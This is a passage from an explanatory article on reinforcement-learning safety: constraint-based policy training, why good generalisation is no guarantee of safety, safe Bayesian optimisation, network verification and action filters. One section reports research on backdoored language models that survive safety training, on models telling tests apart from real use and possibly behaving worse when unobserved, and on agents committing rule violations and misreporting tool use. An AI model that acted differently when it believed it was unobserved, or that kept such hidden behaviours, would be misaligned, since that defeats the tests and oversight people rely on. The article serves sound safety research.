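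$$\min_{G} \sum_{k} G_k^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \alpha \sum_{k} M_{jk}\, G_k \ge c_j - \pi(a_j \mid s_j) - b_j \;\text{ for all } j$$

This is a quadratic program, which standard solvers can handle. Keeping the artificial returns small preserves as much of the real rewards' influence as possible. If the constraint at U1 were a probability of at least 0.55, the artificial return would be zero, since the batch is already expected to raise the probability to 0.60. If the constraints conflict, the program has no solution, but the designer can allow some violation with a penalty.

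A constraint can also cover a region, such as all states in which a pole leans far to the left. The algorithm divides the region into a list of points and, in each episode, constrains only the worst one. One version picks the point where the policy falls furthest short of the prescribed probability. The other picks the point that needs the largest artificial return. The two versions can pick different points. Suppose the probability at state A is 0.3 too low and rises by 0.1 per unit of return, so it needs a return of 3. If the probability at state B is 0.2 too low but rises by only 0.02 per unit, it needs a return of 10. The first version then picks A and the second picks B.

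Varga and colleagues expect the whole region to satisfy the constraint eventually if the network is flexible enough, but they do not prove it. In a test with four small discs in the state space, each divided into 30 points, both versions met the constraints by the ninth episode.

Solving for the returns takes time proportional to $m^3$, where $m$ is the number of constraints, whether they are equalities or inequalities. For an episode of $n$ steps with $A$ actions, the algorithm also needs on the order of $(An + m)\,m$ kernel values. An episode of 200 steps with two actions and 18 constraints needs about 7,500, which is manageable. Finding the largest required return over a region requires computing kernel values at every point on the list, while finding the largest shortfall only requires running the policy at those points.

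### CartPole and Lunar Lander

Varga and colleagues tested the algorithm on two standard tasks, using a fully connected network with a hidden layer of 5,000 units. In CartPole, the agent pushes the cart left or right and earns a reward for each step the pole stays up, for at most 200 steps. An agent passes if it averages 195 over 100 episodes.

The 18 constraints cover nine cart positions. If the pole leans 0.25 radians to the right, the probability of pushing left must be at most 0.05, and if it leans equally far to the left, that probability must be at least 0.95. With these constraints, the agent learned to balance the pole in about five episodes, across ten random seeds. It satisfied the constraints after two or three episodes. Six regional constraints, each with 50 points, worked nearly as well.

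In the standard version of CartPole, an episode ends once the pole leans by more than 12 degrees, or 0.21 radians. If the researchers kept that limit, the agent could never act in any of the 18 states. It must then have learned to balance largely because training on made-up samples at unvisited states also changed its action probabilities at the states it did visit. That would be an example of useful generalisation, though the paper does not present it that way.

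Lunar Lander is harder. The state is eight numbers, and the agent can fire one of three engines or do nothing. Varga and colleagues watched unconstrained agents fail, mostly by hitting the ground too fast or tipping over, and wrote 11 constraints to prevent these failures. For example, the lander should fire its main engine with a probability of at least 0.95 when it is falling quickly near the ground. The constrained agent landed successfully after a few episodes, but after 500 its average score was still just below the pass mark of 200.

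The only comparison learning curves come from DoubleDQN, trained without constraints. It learned about ten times more slowly on Lunar Lander but ended with slightly higher scores. Because DoubleDQN is a different algorithm, the comparison can't show how much of the speedup came from the constraints. Plain REINFORCE with the same network would have been a better baseline.

The speed is also less surprising because the constraints have the agent push towards the side the pole is leaning to, which is most of the solution to CartPole. The researchers acknowledge that an agent following these constraints can already balance the pole, and that badly chosen constraints can lower its final score.

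### How safe the result is

According to Varga and colleagues, carefully chosen constraints and a successful optimisation guarantee safety. They report scores, losses and some action probabilities, but not how often the lander crashed during training. The abstract in their university record refers to improvements in "speed and safety", while the abstract of the full paper has "speed and transparency", which fits the evidence better.

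The agent may do what the constraints are supposed to prevent for the first two or three episodes, before the constraints hold, because the network starts untrained and gives each action in CartPole a probability of about 0.5. Other researchers use "safe" more strictly. RSGF-RL, which *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends to humanoid and flying robots, is designed to satisfy its constraints with high probability throughout learning. Those constraints also apply to whole trajectories instead of single actions.

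A policy that satisfies the constraint can still choose a wrong action. If the right action has a probability of 0.95 and the agent spends 20 steps in such states, it has a 64% chance of taking at least one wrong action. Stricter limits are possible, but softmax never reduces a probability to exactly zero.

A more serious problem arises when the policy strongly favors the wrong action. Suppose action 1 has a probability of 0.001 at U4, but the designer decides it is the right action and prescribes 0.95. Because the current probability is so close to 0, the formula gives an artificial return of about 950. The update then raises the logit from −6.9 to about 940, when 2.9 would have been enough. It also raises the logit at V by about 760, which erases whatever the agent had learned there. Varga and colleagues avoided this problem by starting from a network that gave the actions roughly equal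 probabilities at every state. The problem is more likely to occur with a trained policy that needs correcting.

To reduce errors in the prediction, they use a low learning rate, which they call lazy learning. In a run without constraints, the average error was about 0.05% at a learning rate of 0.001. With constraints, a lower learning rate still makes the real data's effect smaller, but the algorithm calculates larger artificial returns to produce the same prescribed change. Halving $\alpha$ doubles these returns, so the constrained part of the step stays as large as before. Prescribing only part of the change in each episode would make the prediction more accurate, but the constraint would stay unmet for longer.

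The constraints hold only at the chosen points. Varga and colleagues argue that a smooth policy will have similar probabilities nearby, so a grid of points is enough. The policy they plotted for CartPole is smooth, but they give no bound on how quickly a policy can change between points. Grids also soon become too large. A grid with ten values for each of CartPole's four state variables would need 10,000 constraints, and solving for the returns would take on the order of $10^{12}$ operations per episode. They accept that the method scales badly to states with many dimensions.

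Someone also has to know the right action in advance. Varga and colleagues concede this too, and recommend the method for physical systems in which experts can identify the dangerous states and what to do there. The method can't prescribe action probabilities for situations nobody has thought of.

The wide, shallow network is probably the least worrying limitation. Kernel drift would ruin a forecast of the whole training run, but this algorithm recomputes the kernel in every episode and uses it for only one update. The researchers note that one can also compute the kernel for more complex networks, though they did not test the algorithm on any.

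### Later methods for chosen inputs

The idea seems to have attracted little interest outside the original group. In 2026, St-Arnaud and colleagues reviewed earlier uses of the tangent kernel in reinforcement learning and did not mention the idea.

*Deep Q-learning* (Varga, Kulcsár and Haghir Chehreghani, 2022), a later paper by the original researchers, again adds calculated rewards to the training data, but to keep value learning stable rather than to prescribe behaviour at particular states. Its method replaces both the frozen copy of the network and the randomly sampled memory of past steps. In three simple tasks, the method performed about as well as DoubleDQN, and sometimes better.

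In *Controlled Descent Training*, Andersson, Varga and colleagues (2023) apply the idea to supervised learning, using artificial labels instead of artificial returns. They also add a test that the 2021 paper lacked, checking before training whether the kernel has enough rank for artificial labels to bring the outputs to any desired values. Two identical inputs fail this test because the network can't give them different outputs.

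The guarantee that training converges applies only while the starting kernel remains a good approximation. With a learning rate of 1 and a single hidden layer, the kernel changed so quickly that the network ended further from the correct labels than it had started. At more moderate learning rates, the method consistently reached a lower average error than ordinary gradient descent when predicting house prices. In one run, though, the network ended closer to the correct price than under ordinary training for only 253 of the 357 training examples.

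Research on repairing neural networks offers a stronger way to handle regions. A network with ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs and output zero otherwise, divides its input space into many small regions and is linear within each one. If a linear condition on the outputs holds at every corner of such a region, it holds at every point inside. *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) uses this to reduce a requirement on infinitely many inputs to a requirement on a finite list of points. In one of its examples, the output has to lie between −0.8 and −0.4 for every input from 0.5 to 1.5. Ordinary weight changes would also shift the boundaries between the linear regions, so the method uses the original weights to decide which units are active and edits only a separate copy that computes the values.

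With two actions, a probability of at least 0.95 means that one logit exceeds the other by at least 2.94. Because this condition is linear, the same technique could in principle enforce it over a whole region of a policy's state space, which checking the worst of 50 points cannot do. The difficulty is again the number of dimensions, since a box in eight dimensions has 256 corners even before the network's own boundaries divide it further.

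An edit can also cause unwanted changes in the network's outputs elsewhere, as the constraint at U1 did at U2. *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees* (2021) addresses this with repairs guaranteed to stay local, and reports fewer negative side effects than earlier methods.

These repairs control what the network outputs, but a robot can still reach an unsafe state even if the output at each state is safe. A lander that fires its engine as prescribed may still crash if it is already falling too fast. *Learning to Provably Satisfy High Relative Degree Constraints for Black-Box Systems* (Bouvier, Nagpal and Mehr, 2024) constrains the state itself. It makes the policy affine (linear plus a constant) in a zone around the unsafe states, and uses this zone to slow the system down before it reaches them. An earlier method, POLICEd RL, could only constrain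 quantities that the controls affect directly, such as a lander's speed. The new method can also constrain quantities with inertia, such as the lander's height.

Bouvier and colleagues prove that such a policy keeps the system out of the unsafe states, whichever reinforcement learning algorithm trained it. The proof requires a deterministic system. They demonstrate the result on an inverted pendulum and a simulated space shuttle landing. The designer no longer has to prescribe an action for each dangerous state, but still has to say which states are unsafe.

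## Why good generalisation does not amount to a safety guarantee

When a policy generalises well, it is tempting to conclude that it will be safe in situations it has never met. The reasoning goes like this:

1. Training taught the policy to act safely at the visited states.
2. Training moves the action probabilities at similar states together.
3. The states the policy will meet in deployment, when people put it to real use, are similar to the visited ones.
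4. The policy will therefore act safely in deployment.

The first three steps are often roughly true, which can make safe behaviour in deployment likely. They do not guarantee it, because a single exception to any of them can be enough to cause an accident.

### How much a clean test record proves

Step 1 usually rests on a test in which nobody saw the policy fail. Softmax gives every action a probability above zero, so the question is how rare the unsafe action is. If the policy takes it at a rate $p$, then $n$ independent samples contain no failure with probability $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that a clean test leaves open at 95% confidence is the one at which this probability is 0.05:

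$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 10,000 samples without a failure, the true failure rate could still be about 3 in 10,000. The table shows what different rates would mean for a system that takes 100 million actions.

| Rate of unsafe action | Chance that 10,000 samples show no failure | Expected failures in 100 million actions | Clean samples needed to rule out this rate |
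|---|---|---|---|
| 3 in 10,000 | 5% | 30,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 90% | 1,000 | 300,000 |
| 1 in a million | 99% | 100 | 3 million |
| 1 in 2 billion | over 99.99% | 0.05 | 6 billion |

A policy that fails once in a million actions would almost certainly pass the test and then fail about 100 times over 100 million actions in use. To show that even one failure in that many actions is unlikely, testers would need billions of samples without a failure.

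The samples also have to be independent. Suppose testers collect 100 responses to each of 100 prompts. If failure depends mainly on the prompt, the effective sample size is closer to 100 than 10,000, and the failure rate could be as high as 3%.

Tests on realistic data can also miss rare failures. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) points out that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of 1 million. The chance of seeing it even once is about 10%. The paper suggests sampling more heavily where failures are likely and then correcting for the bias. For example, suppose the failure occurs only on one kind of prompt, which makes up 1 in 100,000 conversations, and in 1% of responses to it. Testing 10,000 prompts of that kind would produce about 100 failures, but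 the testers have to know which kind of prompt to look for.

*Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of systems that simulate their surroundings, recommends repeatedly exposing physical machines to rare, damaging events and reporting the remaining uncertainty, instead of relying on a single successful demonstration.

These bounds apply only to the distribution the samples came from. If a state has zero probability under that distribution, no number of samples provides direct evidence about it, and the case for safety there depends on steps 2 and 3.

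### Moving together is not ending up in the same place

The kernel formula largely supports step 2 for a single small update if the kernel between the two states is large and positive. But even when the action probabilities at two states change by similar amounts, they can still end up far apart if they started far apart.

Suppose training lowers the probability of an unsafe action at a visited state from 0.5 to 0.001, which means lowering its logit from 0 to −6.9. Suppose also that the kernel stays constant, with a value of 1 between the visited state and itself and 0.8 between the visited state and each of two unvisited states. The unsafe action's logit then falls by 0.8 × 6.9 ≈ 5.5 at both unvisited states. Its probability falls from 0.5 to 0.004 at the first, but only from 0.999 to 0.80 at the second. The update generalised in the right direction and equally strongly to both states, but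 the unsafe action remains likely at the second because its initial probability was so high.

Spillover can also make a harmful action more likely. A delivery robot that has learned to stop whenever something large approaches will probably also stop on a level crossing when a train is coming. The network may represent the two situations similarly, so better generalisation from the first makes the robot more likely to stop in the train's path.

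The first-order prediction also has to be recomputed as the kernel changes, as Varga and colleagues do in every episode. Even a series of these predictions can't be used at the start of training to determine where the policy will end up.

After training, one can get the policy's exact action probabilities at a state by feeding that state to the network, so there is no need to predict them. But this works only for states that someone can specify, and a guarantee has to cover all the others too. Checking more of the states visited in training doesn't help, because policies that agree on those states can differ arbitrarily elsewhere, as Razin and colleagues showed for linear controllers.

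### Similar to a person, different to the network

Step 3 is ambiguous because a network's measure of similarity differs from a person's. *SayDo* (Alt, 2026) tested six models on the same hazards through different interfaces. In one of the eleven tasks, someone in a kitchen asks for a knife to be moved off a chopping board, and the only free surface is a child's toy box. The instruction is harmless in itself, but the safe response is to decline and tell a person.

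Alt ran each task in six settings. They range from a chat question about an imagined robot to a simulated robot arm that the model controls through camera images, one command at a time. Every setting contains the information that reveals the hazard. If the model declines, a scripted operator pushes back up to three times without adding information about the danger.

Across all six models, the share of episodes with an unsafe action rose from 14% in chat to 47% in the simulator, and it rose in all eleven tasks. In the toy-box task, models put the knife in the box in 4 of 240 episodes when they gave a single answer, but in 69 of 120 when they acted step by step. A developer who tested these models only in chat would have had good reason to call them safe on this task.

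The models flagged the hazard before acting in 73% of the unsafe episodes, but in 55% of those where they acted step by step. They also gave way to pushback about twice as often when controlling the robot as in chat. So recognising the hazard carried over between settings better than refusing did.

Three of the six models account for the increase. All three are open-weight models, which anyone can download.

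| Model | Unsafe in chat | Unsafe in the simulator |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 2% | 80% |
| Kimi K3 | 12% | 80% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 42% | 90% |

The pooled rate for the three closed-weight models showed no measurable increase, changing by −1 percentage point (95% interval −13 to 8). Safe behaviour can therefore carry over from chat to robot control, though this evidence comes from only eleven tasks. But DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was as safe in chat as the two GPT models, which stayed at or below 10% in every setting, so a reader could not have distinguished it from them using the chat results alone.

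The experiment compares behaviour, not gradients, so it doesn't show whether a small kernel between chat and robot prompts caused the difference. The settings also ranked differently from task to task. With a candle below a curtain, models acted unsafely in 57 of 60 episodes when they gave a single answer to an image, but in 14 of 60 when they acted step by step on text. Alt notes that some hazards are easier to see in one format than in another, so some of these differences may come from perception rather than from how far safe habits spread.

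### Features that separate training from deployment

A more troubling exception is a network feature that is active in deployment but not in training. If the feature is zero at every training state, plain gradient descent does not change the weights that multiply it. Any behaviour the feature triggers can therefore survive, even if the policy becomes perfectly safe at every training state.

Researchers have built such cases on purpose using backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only when the input contains a trigger. Hubinger and colleagues trained language models with backdoors in 2024, and *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the behaviour persisted through supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback and even adversarial training. Safety training can therefore leave a conditional behaviour intact, though the experiment doesn't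 measure how often one would arise without anybody planting it.

The difference between a test and real use is a natural candidate for such a trigger. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) summarises an earlier finding that frontier models can tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use better than chance, though the best model did worse than a simple human baseline.

More recently, Williams and colleagues at OpenAI gave GPT-5.2 complete records of its own earlier conversations and asked whether each came from a test. It classified 98.9% to 100% of the records from traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of those from real conversations. The clues were often obvious, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. In alignment tests, GPT-5.2 also reasoned about how it was being overseen in 62% to 76% of cases, compared with 0.12% in real use.

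Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for the distinction between real users and evaluators inside six open-weight models. They took 16 pairs of prompts, one telling the model that it is talking to a real user and the other that it is talking to an AI evaluator, and averaged the differences in activations to get a direction. At each model's best layer, this direction separated real chat messages from questions in an honesty test with an AUC above 0.7 (0.5 is chance). Randomly chosen directions did not separate them in the same way. The chat messages and test questions also differ in style and subject, so part of the separation may reflect that.

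Heidari and colleagues also found that in the Olmo models, whose earlier versions are public, the separation between tests and real use was present before any fine-tuning and became clearer with supervised fine-tuning. A developer could therefore start safety training on a model that already has features for telling the two apart. For each model they studied, at least 93.9% of responses contained no sign that the model suspected a test, and the few that did were mostly not those with the strongest internal signal.

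A model's silence about being tested is therefore weak evidence that it hasn't noticed the test. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), in which a developer monitored its own model for remarks about being tested, makes the same point about its results. Anthropic reports that its Mythos 5 model shows significant awareness of being tested and does not always say so.

A model can tell a test from real use without behaving differently in the two. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 describes internal representations that can largely distinguish them, but only modest effects on behaviour so far. Anthropic suppressed such representations in an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. According to the excerpt quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, this modestly increased some kinds of misaligned behaviour, notably cooperation with misuse and with harmful system prompts. This suggests that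 the model may behave somewhat worse in real use than in tests. Anthropic also offers a more benign explanation, that suspecting a test is part of how the model recognises attempts at misuse. If so, the same suspicion would also protect it against misuse in real use.

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, distinguishes two reasons a model might suspect it is being tested. One is that the task itself seems contrived. If users set the same kinds of task in deployment, the model will be about equally suspicious there, and the test remains representative. The other is that the test environment contains clues, such as unusual file names. Suspicion of this kind disappears in deployment. Developers can reduce it by making tests more realistic, but they can't easily show that they have removed every clue.

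### The case for a probabilistic argument

The argument from good generalisation still has some value, even though it falls short of a guarantee. A policy update tends to change action probabilities in similar ways for similar inputs, and desirable behaviour spreads in the same way as undesirable behaviour, such as the misalignment that follows narrow fine-tuning. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) reports an experiment in which two agents trained on the same type of task, one of them with additional feedback on safety. Both were then tested with restricted permissions on a different type of task that neither had trained on. The first agent committed profitable violations in 45.2% of 62 attempts, compared with 27.4% for the agent that had received safety feedback.

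This is a real benefit on an unfamiliar task, but the result is much worse than the training task would have suggested. There, the agent with safety feedback committed no violations of this kind in 48 attempts. By the earlier arithmetic, that result alone is consistent with a rate of up to about 6%. The rate on the new task was more than four times that limit.

A well-founded estimate of the failure rate may be enough to decide whether to release a product, even without certainty. Williams and colleagues try to estimate this rate by taking conversations between users and an existing model, removing the last response and having the new model write its own. An automated grader then counts instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about the use of a tool. They use these counts to predict the new model's failure rates, and the developer can check the predictions after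 release.

The method correctly predicted the direction of change in 84% of cases for kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Where it could be compared with deliberately difficult prompts, it was right 92% of the time, while the prompts were right 54% of the time. Predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. The simulated conversations were much less recognisable as tests, and signs of test recognition were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use.

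However, the predictions are imprecise, with most falling within a factor of two to five of the actual rate. The largest miss for GPT-5.4 was on "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator and behaves as if it had searched for something. The method predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between the simulated and real software environments. Overall, the method's predictions for GPT-5.4 were not reliably more accurate than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model.

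An estimate of this kind avoids the weakest part of step 3, the assumption that deployment states are similar to training states, because it samples from deployment. But the sample comes from past deployment, such as last month's, and users' habits change. Williams and colleagues also warn that their results are weak evidence about a model that suddenly gains new abilities or tools. Finally, the estimate describes normal use. A failure on one prompt in a million is rare for normal users, but an attacker who searches for that prompt can use it every time.

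### Safe exploration with Gaussian processes

A proof based on similarity needs a limit on how much the outcome can change between checked and unchecked states. Safe Bayesian optimisation is an attempt to construct such a proof with an explicit limit. An engineer might use it to improve the settings of a machine, such as a robot's controller, without ever trying a dangerous one. For each setting $x$, an unknown function $f(x)$ gives a safety score, which must stay above a threshold $h$.

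The best-known algorithm, SafeOpt, starts from a few settings known to be safe. It fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an estimate $\mu(x)$ and an uncertainty $\sigma(x)$ for every setting. These come from the measurements so far and from a kernel, which here is a measure of similarity that the engineer chooses in advance. In its simplest form, the algorithm tries a setting only if

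$$\mu(x) - \beta\,\sigma(x) \ge h$$

The factor $\beta$ has to be large enough for the true score to stay within $\beta\sigma(x)$ of the estimate at every setting and at all times, with probability at least $1-\delta$. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, give a value that achieves this:

$$\beta = \|f\|_k + \frac{R}{\sqrt{\lambda}}\sqrt{2\ln\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\delta}\det\!\big(I + \tfrac{1}{\lambda}K\big)\Big)}$$

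Here $K$ contains the kernel values between the settings tried so far, $\lambda$ is the noise variance assumed in the model, and $R$ bounds the actual measurement noise. The remaining term, $\|f\|_k$, is the norm of the unknown function, which roughly measures how large and irregular the function is under the chosen kernel. With a valid upper bound $B$ on this norm, the guarantee is a theorem. *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (2023) states that, without measurement noise, setting $\beta = B$ is enough to ensure that the algorithm never tries an unsafe setting.

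The settings the algorithm considers safe depend heavily on $B$. Suppose the engineer has measured a score of 1 at setting 0, the threshold is 0, and the kernel between two settings at distance $d$ is $e^{-d^2/2}$. With $B = 2$, the algorithm considers every setting up to a distance of 0.47 safe. With $B = 10$, it considers only those up to 0.10 safe. If the engineer assumes $B = 2$ but the true norm is 10, the score at a distance of 0.47 could be as low as −3.5.

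The single measurement fits both assumptions equally well, and more measurements can't show which is correct, because the function could always have a narrow dip between them. Fiedler and colleagues conclude that engineers can hardly ever derive the bound from what they know about a machine. To their knowledge, every implementation had used a rule of thumb for $\beta$ instead, which voids the guarantee. *PACSBO* (2024) explains that too high a bound makes the algorithm overcautious, while too low a bound can lead it to try unsafe settings. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) argues that as long as the safety of such algorithms depends on this bound, nobody can currently ensure it in practice.

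There are two main replies. Fiedler and colleagues propose an algorithm whose safety depends instead on a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how much the score can change per unit of distance. Engineers may find this constant easier to judge for a physical machine, but they still have to know it in advance. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) deliberately overestimates the norm from data and proves that the resulting algorithm is safe with high probability. Functions with arbitrarily large norms can fit any finite set of measurements, so any such proof needs some other assumption about the function.

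These methods also work best when there are few parameters to tune. SafeOpt searches a discrete list of candidates, which becomes unmanageable as the number of dimensions grows, and Fiedler and colleagues describe their extension as suitable for moderately high dimensions. The methods can therefore tune a controller, but they can't certify a neural network with millions or billions of weights.

### Verifying a policy network

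Someone who has a policy network's weights can calculate how smooth the network is, whereas an engineer with an unknown machine has to assume it. Suppose the logit of the unsafe action, relative to a single safe alternative, is at most −6.9 at every point of a grid, so the action's probability there is at most about 0.001. The probability stays below 0.01 everywhere if the logit rises by no more than 2.3 between points.

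If the logit changes by at most 10 per unit of distance, each grid point covers a radius of 0.23. In a state space with eight numbers between 0 and 1, where distance means the largest difference in any one number, 6,561 points are enough. If the logit can change by 100 per unit, the grid needs about 55 billion points. Varga and colleagues are therefore right in principle that a grid suffices for a smooth policy, but the number of points depends heavily on how smooth the policy is. A bound that holds for the whole network is also often much larger than the actual rate of change in most places.

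Formal verification uses the network's structure to avoid checking so many points. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) describes the basic problem as having three parts: the network, a set of possible inputs and a set of unsafe outputs. For example, the inputs could be all sensor readings consistent with an obstacle straight ahead, and the unsafe outputs could be those in which "forward" has the highest value. A verifier proves that no input in the set leads to an unsafe output, finds one that does, or stops without an answer.

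One way to verify a network is to search for a counterexample. Another is to pass the whole set of inputs through the network at once and calculate bounds on the output. Suppose a network has one input $x$ between 0 and 1 and two hidden units, $\max(0, x)$ and $\max(0, x - 0.5)$. Its output is the first unit minus the second, which never exceeds 0.5. But if the verifier bounds each unit separately, the first lies between 0 and 1 and the second between 0 and 0.5, so the calculated upper bound on the output is 1.

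If safety requires an output of at most 0.6, this calculation does not prove that the requirement is met. The verifier then splits the inputs into smaller ranges and calculates a bound for each. For inputs from 0 to 0.5, the bound is 0.5 and the proof succeeds. The other half must be split into eight pieces before every bound falls below 0.6. Together, these few calculations prove the requirement for infinitely many inputs, which testing inputs one at a time could not do.

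The number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of inputs and units. The general problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. Marzari and colleagues compare tools on fully connected policies that are tiny compared with language models. The policies are for CartPole, Lunar Lander, aircraft collision avoidance and rejoining an aircraft formation.

Finding all the unsafe inputs is even harder. For one collision-avoidance network, an exact method took 6,352 seconds to map the whole unsafe region, while an approximate method mapped 90.5% of it in 0.3 seconds. For Lunar Lander, three approximate methods found only about 75% to 77% of the unsafe region, in 12 to 85 seconds. Developers can use such incomplete maps to decide where to retrain or which states to avoid, but the maps do not certify the rest of the state space as safe, because they can miss about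 a quarter of the unsafe region.

Marzari and colleagues consider the verification of transformers, the architecture of language models, an open problem. Many verifiers rely on the network being piecewise linear, and a transformer's attention and softmax are not. Its behaviour also depends on a text of variable length instead of a fixed list of sensor readings. Even a much faster verifier would need a definition of unsafe outputs. "Never choose forward" is easy to define, but nobody can write a mathematical condition that covers every harmful answer.

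The methods that scale best also examine only one decision at a time. A policy can pass this check at every step and still cause an accident, as with the lander that is already falling too fast. To rule out such accidents, the verifier has to analyse the policy and its environment together over many steps, which requires a reliable model of the environment. The bounds become looser with every step. Marzari and colleagues also note that there is no standard benchmark for comparing such methods.

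### Filtering actions instead of trusting the policy

The remaining approach requires no proof about the policy. An action filter, often called a shield, sits between the policy and the machine and blocks or replaces unsafe actions before they take effect. A policy that proposes an unsafe action once in a million times will do so about 100 times in 100 million actions. A correct filter stops all the unsafe ones, and would do so even if every proposed action were unsafe. As long as training doesn't alter the filter, policy updates can't weaken this protection, however they change the policy at unvisited states.

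A filter has to account for more than the next step. A robot that travels at 2 metres per second and can brake at 1 metre per second squared needs 2 metres to stop. If the filter blocks only the action that would drive the robot into a wall, it intervenes when a crash is already unavoidable. The filter must keep the robot within a set of states from which it can always remain safe. A control barrier function describes such a set mathematically and gives a condition that each action must meet to keep the robot inside it.

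This makes the guarantee depend on the model of the machine instead of the policy. If engineers know the equations of motion, they can derive the set and obtain a strong guarantee over long periods. Otherwise, they can train a second neural network to approximate the set, but verifying that network raises the same difficulties as verifying the first. According to Marzari and colleagues, researchers have so far demonstrated shields mainly on small problems with discrete states. The model can also be wrong. For example, if the brakes worked less well on a wet floor than the model assumes, the 2 metres would be too short.

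A filter on a language model that operates software can enforce rules about actions that a program can recognise. For example, it can block emails to addresses outside the company, regardless of the prompt or how training has changed the model. But it can't reliably detect whether an email to a colleague is misleading, so protection against misleading emails still depends on how well the model's honesty generalises.
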